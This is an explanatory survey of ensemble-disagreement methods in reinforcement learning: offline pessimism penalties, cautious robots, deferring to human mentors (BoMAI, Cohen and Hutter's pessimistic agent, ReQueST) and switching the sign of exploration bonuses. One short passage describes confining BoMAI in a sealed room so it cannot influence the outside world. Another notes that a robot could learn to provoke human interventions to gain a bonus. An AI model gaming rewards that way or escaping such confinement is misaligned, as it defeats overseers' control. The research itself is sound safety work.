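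MOPO's and MOReL's terms can give opposite results. Suppose five members predict that the robot will stop at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. MOPO's term, the largest standard deviation, is 0.1, and MOReL's, the largest gap between predictions, is 4. Now suppose all five predict 2 metres with a standard deviation of 3, because the floor is slippery and the robot has slid on it hundreds of times. MOPO's term is 3 and MOReL's is zero, so MOPO penalises a risk that the models already describe well. Where data are missing, as in the first case, MOPO depends on the members' standard deviations being large, but training does nothing to ensure that. Taking the largest one probably helps, because a single high value is enough to trigger the penalty.

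MOReL also applies its measure differently, by setting a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues train four dynamics models, and wherever these differ by more than the threshold, an imagined rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and collects a large negative reward at every step. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. For example, a robot could cross a newly polished stretch of floor if the corridor beyond it were familiar.

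Kidambi and colleagues prove an approximate version of the lower bound. A policy's value under MOReL's rules can exceed its true value by at most an amount that depends on the model's largest error in the states MOReL treats as known, plus any error in the starting distribution. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a 1% error in the known states allows a gap of 198, nearly the full range of possible values (−100 to 100). The theorem also assumes a guarantee of the model's accuracy in those states, and in practice the ensemble's disagreement threshold stands in for that guarantee.

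Both papers report results on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The "no penalty" column shows the method MOPO builds on, and "imitation" means copying the behaviour policy.

| Dataset | Imitation | No penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mixed | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
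| Walker, medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |

MOPO beat the version without a penalty on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was the hopper with partly expert data, where MOPO scored less than half as much as that version and simple imitation did far better than both. MOReL averaged 64.4 over the 12 datasets and MOPO 36.6, but the two also differ in how they train the policy, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty is better.

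An agent trained with a penalty can still learn behaviour that isn't in the data. Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated cheetah that had learned to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best episode in the data. This worked because the model generalised far enough to support the new movement and the penalty was small enough to allow it.

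Later work still uses both designs. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty and MOReL's early stop as parts that one framework can combine. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stops rollouts in unreliable regions, but gives a reward of zero afterwards instead of a large negative one. This deters the agent only where continuing would have earned more than zero.

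### A robot that slows down

In a physical robot, a penalty can change how the agent acts in an unfamiliar place without keeping it out. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained a small quadrotor and a radio-controlled car to avoid obstacles using a camera. An ensemble takes the current image and a planned sequence of movements and predicts whether the robot will collide. Its members train on bootstrap samples, and the method also switches off random units in each network to get more varied predictions. The robot estimates its risk as

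collision probability = L(mean + λ × standard deviation)

where L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With a mean output of −4, the probability is about 2% if the predictions all agree. If their standard deviation is 2 and λ is 2, it rises to 50%. Disagreement here adds to a safety cost, so a positive λ makes the robot cautious.

The robot multiplies this probability by the square of its speed to get the expected penalty for a collision. Halving the speed cuts the penalty for a crash to a quarter, so when the predictions differ widely, the plan with the lowest expected penalty is usually to go slowly. The robot may still hit something, but gently, and the collision gives it data. As the ensemble members come to agree, the expected penalty for going fast falls and the robot speeds up.

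On the real quadrotor, Kahn and colleagues compared λ = 2 with λ = 0, which ignores uncertainty, in five training runs each. The quadrotor crashed much less with λ = 2, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. A pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. The car was allowed to crash, and with λ = 1 it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with λ = 0. It ended up driving about as well as the λ = 0 version, though this result comes from only two runs of each.

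Any penalty on speed might produce such results, so Kahn and colleagues also ran simulations with a constant in place of the standard deviation. Small constants made the quadrotor no safer, and a large one made it safe but far too slow. The gain therefore came from varying the penalty with the ensemble's disagreement.

### Whether pessimism is optimal

Jin and colleagues give the theoretical argument for pessimism. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode, and at each step it subtracts a term Γ(s, a) from the estimated value of every action. As they point out, this is the standard exploration bonus with its sign flipped. If Γ bounds the estimation error everywhere with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

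2 × expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the path of the best policy. Earlier guarantees usually required the data to cover everything, which logs rarely do. In a related result, *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows that a more conservative update can in certain settings find roughly the best policy within the region the data cover.

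The argument is simplest in a bandit where each action has an average and a bound b on that average's error. A pessimist picks the action with the highest lower limit, which is the average minus b. That action is worth at least its lower limit, which is at least as high as the best action's lower limit. The best action's lower limit is at most 2b below its true value, so the pessimist loses at most twice the best action's b. An optimist picks the action with the highest upper limit, which is the average plus b, and by the same steps loses at most twice the chosen action's b.

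When an agent explores by favoring actions the ensemble disagrees about, the disagreement about an action shrinks each time the agent tries it. With fixed data the disagreement never changes, and the agent may well have picked the action because the disagreement was large.

Jin and colleagues also prove that their method is minimax optimal when dynamics and rewards are linear in known features, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the length of an episode. A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a smaller loss in its own worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, argue that this criterion is too weak to single out pessimism. They study bandits with a fixed number n of trials for each action, and rules that choose the action with the highest

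average reward + α/√n

Here α corresponds to the disagreement weight, and the rule is neutral when α is zero. Xiao and colleagues prove that the rule is minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, for every α within a certain range on either side of zero. The least-tried action determines the worst case for all these values, because a pessimistic rule misses that action when it is the best one and an optimistic rule may choose it when it is bad.

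The rules still behave very differently on particular problems. If the robot's log comes from experienced couriers, it contains many records of good routes and very few of bad ones, so a pessimistic rule will choose a good route while an optimistic rule tries an unrecorded bad one. If the log comes from a faulty robot that took only bad routes, the optimistic rule does better. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable result on every problem.

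They do find a practical reason to favour pessimism. Optimism does better only if the data cover all the bad actions and miss the good ones, while pessimism needs only one good action with plenty of data. Suppose there are ten actions, and the log covers a random five of them well and the rest only once. The guaranteed upper limit on the loss is then lower for pessimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, the figure is only 50%. These figures compare limits on the loss rather than actual losses, but simulations showed the same trend.

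Xiao and colleagues then justify pessimism by another criterion. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if they knew which action was best. By this measure pessimism is nearly optimal, while the optimistic and neutral rules can do arbitrarily badly. But the criterion gives less weight to large losses when the data contain little information about the best action, which is where pessimism fails. A designer with good grounds to think the log missed the best routes has no reason to adopt this criterion.

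### Pessimism about the policy itself

The methods so far apply caution to a model's predictions. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the policy's own parameters, without an ensemble. Limited data leave those parameters uncertain too, so a policy's good average performance is not very reassuring if a small change in its parameters would make it much worse.

At each update, the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected return among those that choose actions with probabilities similar to its current policy's. It works out which change would improve that worse policy and applies the change to its current policy. Mani and colleagues model the uncertainty about the parameters as a bell curve that narrows as data arrive. Under this model and a linear approximation, the worse policy has the most likely parameters among those in, say, the bottom 5% for expected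 return.

In practice, a rare action changes the policy more if it turns out worse than average than if it turns out better. In a simplified case, which uses the search distance from Mani and colleagues' illustration, the action is three standard deviations from the policy's usual choice. Its influence on the update is about 30% larger than usual if it turns out worse than average and about 24% smaller if it turns out better.

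Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing safe-learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. It improved safety, task performance or both in every case. Very unsafe episodes also became less common, which matters more for safety than the average does. The comparison slightly favours SHAPO, because Mani and colleagues tuned its two extra settings but kept the original algorithms' settings fixed. Applying the same kind of adjustment only to the value function didn't make exploration safer.

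It is less clear that SHAPO becomes bolder as it learns. Mani and colleagues expect it to become less cautious as new data reduce uncertainty, but their main experiments keep the search distance constant. Under their formula, a constant distance makes SHAPO more pessimistic over time, because the same distance reaches increasingly unlikely parameters. A schedule that shrinks the distance as data arrive also beat the original algorithms.

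### Penalties that never fade

An exploration bonus fades as the agent collects data, but a disagreement penalty discourages the agent from collecting the data that would resolve the disagreement. If the robot avoids the basement because its models disagree about it, it collects no data there, so the models keep disagreeing and the robot keeps away, even if a safe shortcut runs through the basement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that a robot whose uncertainty estimates are too high will be "perpetually scared". They suggest this as one possible reason why their cautious quadrotor never quite reached its target speed.

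An offline agent can't collect new data, so penalizing disagreement doesn't cause its ignorance. The penalty only affects whether the agent acts on a guess or on something the data support.

Pessimism can't make up for data that contain no good behaviour. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on data from random actions and on the same amount of data from a partly trained policy. The simulated hopper scored 2,354 with the first dataset and 3,642 with the second, and a four-legged robot scored 1,001 and 3,663. Their bound also implies that the loss depends on when the best policy would first leave the situations the data cover. With γ = 0.99, this part of the bound has 86% of its full weight if the policy leaves after 15 steps, and less than 1% if it leaves after 500.

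The reply also depends on the dataset staying fixed. Once the robot is at work, it produces new data every day, and a person could steer it through the basement once to settle the question. The penalty made sense while nobody could collect data, but now it needlessly keeps the robot from learning. The designers can turn the penalty into a bonus when the robot moves from offline to online learning, or remain pessimistic only about safety costs while it learns. Kahn and colleagues' robot avoids part of the problem because its penalty falls on speed, so it still enters unfamiliar places and learns from them. That works only where a mistake at low speed does little damage, which is true of hitting a wall but not of falling down a staircase.

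## The case for asking for help when members disagree

When a robot's models disagree about what would happen on a staircase, the robot can learn the answer without driving onto the stairs. Someone who works in the building already knows what would happen, and could take the controls and steer the robot to the lift, or label an image of the robot on the top step as unsafe.

People who favour asking for help accept both the case for seeking disagreement and the case for avoiding it. They conclude that the agent should get the observation but let a mentor choose how to get it. This works only if a mentor is available, knows more than the agent, and gives an answer that covers whatever the members disagreed about.

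### Giving up control at a threshold

The simplest case for asking for help comes from imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy an expert instead of maximising a reward. A standard method is DAgger, which *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises as asking the expert for the right action in the states the robot itself reaches. The robot gets corrections for the situations its mistakes lead to, but only after it has made those mistakes.

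*EnsembleDAgger* (2018) lets an ensemble decide who acts. Several copies of the policy train on the expert's actions, and in each new state every copy proposes an action. *CubeDAgger* (2025) gives the exact rule, under which the robot acts for itself only if both of these hold:

|expert's action − average proposal| ≤ first threshold

standard deviation of the proposals ≤ second threshold

Suppose four members propose steering angles of 9, 10, 10 and 11 degrees in a corridor. Their standard deviation is about 0.7 degrees, so with a threshold of 5 degrees the robot keeps control. In front of a pillar, two members propose 20 degrees to the left and two propose 20 degrees to the right. Steering by the average would take the robot straight into the pillar, although following any one member would avoid it. The standard deviation is 20 degrees, so the expert takes over.

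The first condition catches cases where the robot's ensemble members agree on the wrong action, which disagreement can't reveal. But it requires the expert to supply an action at every step, so it is available only during training. After that, the robot can use only the second condition. *EnsembleDAgger* reports better performance and safety than earlier variants of DAgger in balancing a pendulum, and also tests the method on a simulated running cheetah. The method assumes that the expert, once in control, keeps the system on a safe path.

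A fixed threshold can also make the robot ask for help it doesn't need. At the pillar, the robot could have passed safely by following any single member. In tests on a real robot, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compared EnsembleDAgger with a method in which the robot asks for a physical correction only when its policy can't produce any movement that fits the task. The second method needed human control for a smaller share of each run. The comparison counted a question answered in words as a single step of human effort, which favours a method that uses such questions.

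### Expected information gain as a reason to defer

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the same idea to BoMAI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Instead of an ensemble, BoMAI has a very large set of world models and a set of policies that its human mentor might be following. It assigns a probability to each model and each policy, and updates these probabilities as observations arrive.

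In an ordinary episode, BoMAI follows the plan that earns the most reward according to its single most probable world model. In an exploratory episode, the mentor chooses every action. The chance that an episode will be exploratory is

p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant that the designers choose. The gain measures how much one episode under the mentor's control would be expected to change the agent's probabilities, both for world models and for mentor policies. Plan2Explore approximates a similar quantity with the variance of its members' predictions and uses it as a reward. BoMAI uses it only to decide who acts.

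Suppose the robot thinks the basement door is equally likely to be open or shut, and knows that the mentor passes the door in one episode out of ten. An episode with the mentor then has an expected gain of 0.1 bits. If η is 0.5 per bit, the mentor has a 5% chance of controlling the next episode. BoMAI defers only to learn things that the mentor's behaviour would reveal, so if the robot is certain that the mentor never goes to the basement, the expected gain is zero and the robot won't ask, however much its models disagree about the door.

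The mentor's work shrinks because there is only a finite amount to learn. An exploratory episode happens with probability p and has an expected gain of at least p/η, so each episode yields at least p²/η in expectation. All the gains together can't exceed H, the entropy of the agent's starting beliefs. Averaged over the worlds that the agent considers possible, this gives

expected sum of p² over all episodes ≤ η × H

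With H at 20 bits and η at 0.5, the sum is at most 10, so p can be 10% or more in at most 1,000 episodes on average. The sum may be larger in the actual world if the agent initially thought that world unlikely, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its expected value is still finite. Even so, the mentor may never be able to leave for good. If p were 1/i in the i-th episode, for example, the mentor would act about 14 times in the first million episodes and would still act occasionally after that.

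Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI's reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results assume that H is finite and that the agent's sets include the true world and the mentor's true policy, each with probability above zero. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a set large enough to plausibly include them, such as all computable functions, makes the agent impossible to run.

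Exploration under this scheme is as safe as the mentor, but ordinary episodes lack that protection. BoMAI plans with its most probable model and applies no penalty for uncertainty, so if that model represents a staircase as a ramp, the agent may drive down it. Cohen and colleagues base their safety argument on confinement instead. The agent runs in a sealed room with an operator and receives all of an episode's reward before the door opens, so it can't increase that reward by influencing the outside world.

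### A pessimist that asks

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is cautious when it acts for itself. It takes its world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across these models.

Suppose the robot has four models and two routes, with values between 0 and 1:

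| World model | Probability | Basement shortcut | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5% | 0 | 0.6 |

At β = 0.90 the robot considers the first three models, which total 95%. The shortcut is worth at least 0.8 in all of them, so the robot takes it. At β = 0.96 the robot must also consider the fourth model, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to zero, so it takes the corridor. The remaining 5% therefore affects the choice only when β is above 0.95.

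A pessimist of this kind would never find out whether the fourth model was right, which is the problem with any penalty that never fades. Cohen and Hutter rely on the mentor for the missing exploration. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if

mentor's value > agent's own worst-case value + Z

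where Z is a random positive number, for instance uniform between 0 and 2. At β = 0.96 the robot's worst-case value is 0.6. If it draws the first world and a mentor who uses the shortcut, the mentor's value is 0.9, so the robot defers if Z is below 0.3, which has a probability of 15%. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero, because then no plan of its own is acceptable.

BoMAI might call the mentor to find out the colour of a wall, if that were informative enough. The pessimistic agent normally calls only when the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent could guarantee by itself.

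Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of this agent's policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and that its chance of deferring goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as the robot tipping over on the stairs. For such an event E, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the starting probability of the true world model. The proof uses a twin of that model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c is the twin's starting probability divided by w. Until E happens, both models fit every observation equally well, so the data can't make the twin less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must then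 choose another plan or defer.

The theorem is attractive because designers don't need to foresee or describe E. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long period at the start, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. The same reasoning applies to harmless novelties. The first trip through a safe shortcut is also an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves it to the mentor.

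The proofs assume that the agent's sets of models include the true world and the true mentor, that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive amount, and that the set of world models includes the twins. The performance results describe the limit of infinite time, and the agent can be run only with very simple sets of models.

More recent work has strengthened the theory. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes its own plans risky. Its total loss compared with the best mentor grows more slowly than time, but the paper leaves a computable version to future work. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can transfer knowledge between similar states, both its total loss and its number of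 questions grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are permanent.

### Questions about imagined behaviour

An agent that hands over control is already close to whatever its models disagree about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the agent ask about situations it has only imagined. Their method, ReQueST, learns what a person wants and which states are dangerous:

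1. The system trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, with no person involved.
2. It uses this model to generate imagined behaviour on which an ensemble of four reward models disagrees.
3. A person labels each imagined step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models train on the labels.
4. The system repeats the second and third steps until the person is satisfied, and an agent then plans with the learned rewards.

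Reddy and colleagues measure disagreement by how far each member's predicted label probabilities lie from the ensemble's average. Their formula equals the information gain from a label.

Disagreement is only one of four ways ReQueST chooses questions. The system also generates the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so that the person can catch mistaken predictions an agent would exploit. It generates the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward to collect examples of dangerous behaviour, and behaviour that differs as much as possible from anything labelled so far. A further term can keep the generated behaviour realistic enough for a person to judge.

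The clearest test of safety was a simple navigation task with a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the corner far from the trap, and in the test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. After training with ReQueST, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could get feedback only on states that the agent had visited. They learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

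This test suited ReQueST well. Reddy and colleagues placed the trap where the agent seldom went in training, and wrote the dynamics model by hand. Each question was about a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, which the real agent could not have made. When the starting corner was the same in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, or did worse, because real experience was more useful than imagined experience. ReQueST did beat both methods in a racing game played from images, even though the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. The comparison methods rarely left the road, so they had few examples of danger.

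Removing the questions chosen by disagreement hurt performance in the navigation task and in a test with handwritten digits. In the racing game, removing the questions about low predicted reward hurt most. Disagreement is probably a poor way to find dangers absent from the data if all the members mistakenly predict safety.

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users who knew the true rewards. The researchers' claim that the agent learns about unsafe states without visiting them applies only to the labelling stage. The environment model first needs data, which they collected by having the agent take random actions, and these can lead it into danger. They propose reusing the model for many tasks, so that the harm occurs only once, or training it on safe demonstrations by experts.

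In ReQueST, the person judges whether an outcome would be bad, not whether it would occur. If the robot's dynamics models disagree about whether its wheels would grip the top step, labelling a picture of the fall as unsafe doesn't show how likely the fall is.

### A bonus with a mask near danger

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, combine human judgement with an exploration bonus. A person first watches the agent and labels states as dangerous or safe. An ensemble of four networks, called the Blocker, learns to imitate these labels. The agent then maximises the sum over each episode of

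(1 − λ) × reward + λ × c × disagreement × (1 − danger)^α

where disagreement is the variance of the dynamics models' predictions, danger is the Blocker's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and c and α are constants. With α = 2, the agent keeps 81% of the bonus where the estimated danger is 0.1 and only 1% where it is 0.9. The weight λ starts at no more than one half and falls as the models come to agree.

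Before each action, the agent also simulates the next few steps. If the Blocker predicts a catastrophe in those steps, an automatic planner replaces the agent's action with a safer one. The person's part ends earlier, with the labelling phase, which lasted about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the simulated four-legged robot. At a tenth of a second per label, three hours is about 108,000 labels.

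Looking ahead mattered when the agent couldn't stop immediately. In one task, a puck needed about 13 steps to stop from its top speed of 0.025, because its speed could change by only 0.002 per step. An earlier method that judged only the next action failed with this puck, though it prevented crashes with one that could stop immediately. Xu and colleagues' method came close to zero catastrophes with both.

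They credit the bonus with their agent's faster learning in the task with the more agile puck, where the earlier method had the same safety checks. But their agent also received a graded penalty near danger, whereas the earlier method applied a penalty only when it blocked an action. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the bonus contributed.

The mask depends on the average prediction of the Blocker's four networks, but not on how much they disagree. The average is informative where people have labelled similar states. In a part of the building that nobody labelled, the average could be low by accident. The dynamics models would probably disagree most there, so the agent could receive the full bonus for approaching an unlabelled danger.

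### When curiosity leads to the supervisor

An exploration bonus and a handover threshold conflict when both depend on the same disagreement. Suppose a robot gets a bonus equal to its ensemble's disagreement and hands control to a supervisor when disagreement passes 1. Disagreement is 0.2 in a familiar corridor, 0.8 in a storeroom and 3 on the staircase. The bonus leads the robot to the staircase, where it calls for help. If the supervisor steers it back to the corridor, it collects no data about the stairs. The ensemble members still disagree about them, so the robot returns the next day and calls for help again.

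Handing control to a person keeps the bonus from fading, so the agent never stops calling for help. Even without this loop, people can supervise only so much training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) lists fatigue, delay and cost as limits on how long and how widely they can do it.

The designers could stop giving the bonus when disagreement is above the threshold. The storeroom would then score highest, and the robot would explore it without help. But the robot would no longer seek out the most informative questions, and it would learn nothing about the staircase until a delivery happened to take it there.

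Penalizing disagreement steers a policy away from the states that an exploration bonus would draw it toward. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a world model for a robot that handles objects also predicts whether the operator is about to take over. The policy receives separate penalties for predicted takeovers, ensemble disagreement, and predicted drops and slips. This spares the operator work, but it also gives up the exploration bonus, so disagreement that the operator could have resolved may persist.

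*Q-OIL* (2026) takes the opposite approach and adds a bonus to the steps in which a person intervenes, so that the robot explores actions like the person's corrections. The robot could learn to cause interventions, because an ordinary value function, or critic, would pass the bonus back to earlier actions, including the mistake that made the person step in.

*Q-OIL* prevents this with two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus at the current step but uses the first critic's estimate for all later steps. The bonus therefore goes to the correction but not to the mistake before it.

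The same separation would weaken a disagreement bonus, since much of Plan2Explore's success came from planning many steps ahead. A designer might still let the agent value future disagreement below the threshold, but stop counting it once the agent hands over control. Using information gain only to decide who acts, as BoMAI does, removes the agent's incentive to seek disagreement.

*Q-OIL* rewards the intervention itself, and *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* penalises disagreement, so neither of these recent systems rewards disagreement and then gives a person control when disagreement is high. Xu and colleagues' agent does seek disagreement, but it explores after the person has left.

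Better timing can also reduce the operator's load. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained a policy to decide when an exploring robot should alert its operator. In simulations, the robot covered more ground and made more progress per alert with this policy than with a fixed threshold. In closely matched situations, it explored 7.7 square metres more after an intervention than when it continued alone.

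Some requests for help can be handled without a person. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a second model to detect when a robot is making no progress and steer it back towards situations that earlier interventions led to. People handle the cases this model can't resolve. Its results suggest that the main problem in such training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) has an agent look up outside information when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar application. A delivery robot could likewise check a floor plan before calling anyone, although the plan wouldn't show a wet floor.

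### What the mentor doesn't know

The members may disagree about something that the mentor doesn't understand either. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person watching an agent may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if that person would never happen to take those actions. This is a reason to let the mentor act instead of only approving or blocking what the agent proposes. Both idealised agents rely on people's ability to avoid danger, whereas ReQueST and the Blocker need people to recognise it.

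Uncertain advice can still help. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) varied an adviser's uncertainty artificially. With advice about every state, the agent's total reward was 9,900 at an uncertainty of zero, 7,974 at 0.4 and 1,503 at 0.8, compared with 698 without advice. But when an artificial adviser covered only 20% of the states, the total at an uncertainty of 0.8 was 524, which is worse than with no advice. An agent that defers whenever its members disagree does not account for the mentor's uncertainty, so it also needs some estimate of how much the mentor knows about the particular question.

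People may also intervene inconsistently. *GAINS* (2026) learns the whole range of returns that follow an action, not just the average, and selects actions by the lower end of that range. In simulation and on two real robots, it trained more efficiently and explored more safely than existing intervention-based methods. The agent remains pessimistic after a person has helped, which makes sense if the help is unreliable.

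For cases where no capable mentor exists, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets an agent abstain in unfamiliar situations and receive a reward of zero. This works only when doing nothing is safe, as it is for a robot in a corridor but not for a car on a motorway. The paper also proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be better than abstaining.

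### What the mentor's actions leave unanswered

A handover shows the agent what the mentor does and what follows, but not what would have happened if the agent had continued. Suppose the robot is about to use a ramp beside the stairs, and its ensemble members disagree about whether the ramp is too steep. If the mentor takes the lift instead, the ensemble gets data about the lift, but its members still disagree about the ramp. BoMAI's theorems are limited in the same way, since they guarantee accurate predictions for the mentor's policy and the agent's own, but not for other policies.

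*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes the practical difficulty of learning from a person's corrections. These may be far from anything the robot's policy would do, so the stored data mix two kinds of behaviour. If the robot freely picks the action with the highest estimated value, it favours actions whose values are overestimated, as an offline agent does. If it imitates everything in the data, old corrections keep holding it back after its own policy has improved.

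ReQueST partly avoids this, because the person can label simulations of the agent's own behaviour, such as driving down the ramp. The labels are only as reliable as the model that produced the simulation. Designers can also let the robot try its own action under supervision where a mistake would do little damage, but this brings back some of the risk that asking was meant to avoid.

An agent can also do better than its mentor by choosing among the actions the mentor has shown it. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions that earn 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The pessimistic agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter prove, under a technical condition on how hard such actions are to identify, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never take an action that its mentor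 would never take. If nobody in the building ever uses the ramp, the robot almost certainly won't use it either, even if it is safe.

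## The sign as a setting chosen by phase, role or task

An exploration bonus is meant for an agent that can collect new data, and a disagreement penalty for one that can't. The same robot can be in both situations at different times, for example if it trains on old logs over the winter and starts deliveries in the spring. Some researchers therefore treat the sign of the disagreement weight λ as a setting that the designer changes to suit the situation, leaving the ensemble and most of the algorithm unchanged.

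### A taste for epistemic risk

A utility function describes an attitude to risk by converting an outcome into how much somebody wants it. A person for whom each extra pound matters less than the last prefers a certain £5 to an even chance of £2 or £8. A person for whom each extra pound matters more prefers the gamble. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to an agent that doesn't know which of several models of the world is right. Their agent scores a policy by

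(1/β) × log(average over models of exp(β × expected return in that model))

When β is close to zero, the score is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times its variance across the models, so a positive β acts as an exploration bonus and a negative β as a disagreement penalty. The exponential applies to each model's expected return, which already averages out randomness within that model, so the variance reflects only differences between models.

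The exponential can lead to different choices from a weighted standard deviation. In the earlier example, the five ensemble members all valued action A at 5, disagreed widely about B and nearly agreed that C was worth 6. With β = 1 the scores are 5, 6.75 and 6.05, so the agent takes B. With β = −1 they are 5, 3.25 and 5.95, so it takes C. No matter how negative β is, the agent prefers C to A, because every member values C more highly. Subtracting four standard deviations led the agent to take A, so a large enough standard-deviation penalty can make it reject an action that every member values more highly than the one it takes.

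Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tried several values of β in a grid world, averaging over about 100 runs. Risk-seeking agents lost more reward than the neutral agent, and the loss grew with β. Cautious agents behaved almost exactly like the neutral one, apart from a small difference in how often they fell. A positive sign reduced reward here even though the agents were collecting data, perhaps because the neutral agent found the reward without an exploration bonus.

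In a second test, on pricing financial options, an agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while agents with β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. The formula implies that the agent with β closest to zero should have behaved most like an ordinary one. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their training method produces noisy estimates, which may explain the reversed order.

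### One algorithm with either sign

The deep-learning algorithm that Luis and colleagues use with either sign is called QU-SAC. It works as follows:

1. An ensemble of five dynamics models trains on the available data.
2. Each model generates short imagined rollouts from stored states. A separate value function trains on each model's rollouts, which gives five estimates of the same policy's value.
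3. The system generates further rollouts by picking one of the five models at random for each step. On these, an extra network called the U-net learns to predict how uncertain the value is, including uncertainty that arises at later steps.
4. The policy trains to maximise mean value + λ√U, where U is the U-net's prediction. A small additional term keeps its actions varied.

The U-net learns from the recursion described above. Luis and colleagues prove that a version of it gives the exact variance of the value across models. The proof assumes that no state recurs within an episode and that the unknowns in different states are independent. An earlier recursion gave only an upper bound, which was about 36% too high in a small example.

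The deep-learning version is no longer exact. It uses the variance across the five value functions as each step's uncertainty, but those value functions already include later steps, so the recursion counts them again. If the variance were the same at every step and γ were 0.99, U would be about 49 times that variance, and its square root about seven times the standard deviation. A λ of 1 in QU-SAC can therefore have the same effect as a λ of 7 in a method that uses the ensemble's standard deviation directly.

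For exploration, Luis and colleagues set λ to +1. They first tested the exact recursion in small grid worlds. One of these, DeepSea, is a square grid in which the agent drops one row per move and chooses only between left and right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the agent reaches the reward only if it goes right every time. On a grid of 20 rows, random moves would find the reward less than once in 500,000 episodes, and an agent that follows its average experience learns to go left before then. The exact recursion needed the fewest episodes of the methods compared and scaled best to larger grids.

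They then ran QU-SAC on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards and a small penalty for large movements, with five runs of 500 episodes each. It did best overall and on four of the six tasks. On the task of swinging a pendulum upright, agents that ignored disagreement didn't explore enough to find the reward. Agents that used the variance across value functions without the recursion found it only in some runs, while QU-SAC found it consistently.

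For learning from fixed data, they set λ to −1 and used 12 datasets from the D4RL benchmark, again with five runs each. The table shows average scores.

| | MOPO | λ = 0 | Penalty without recursion | QU-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value function per dynamics model | 52.1 | 48.8 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Lower of two value functions per model | 66.8 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 70.2 |

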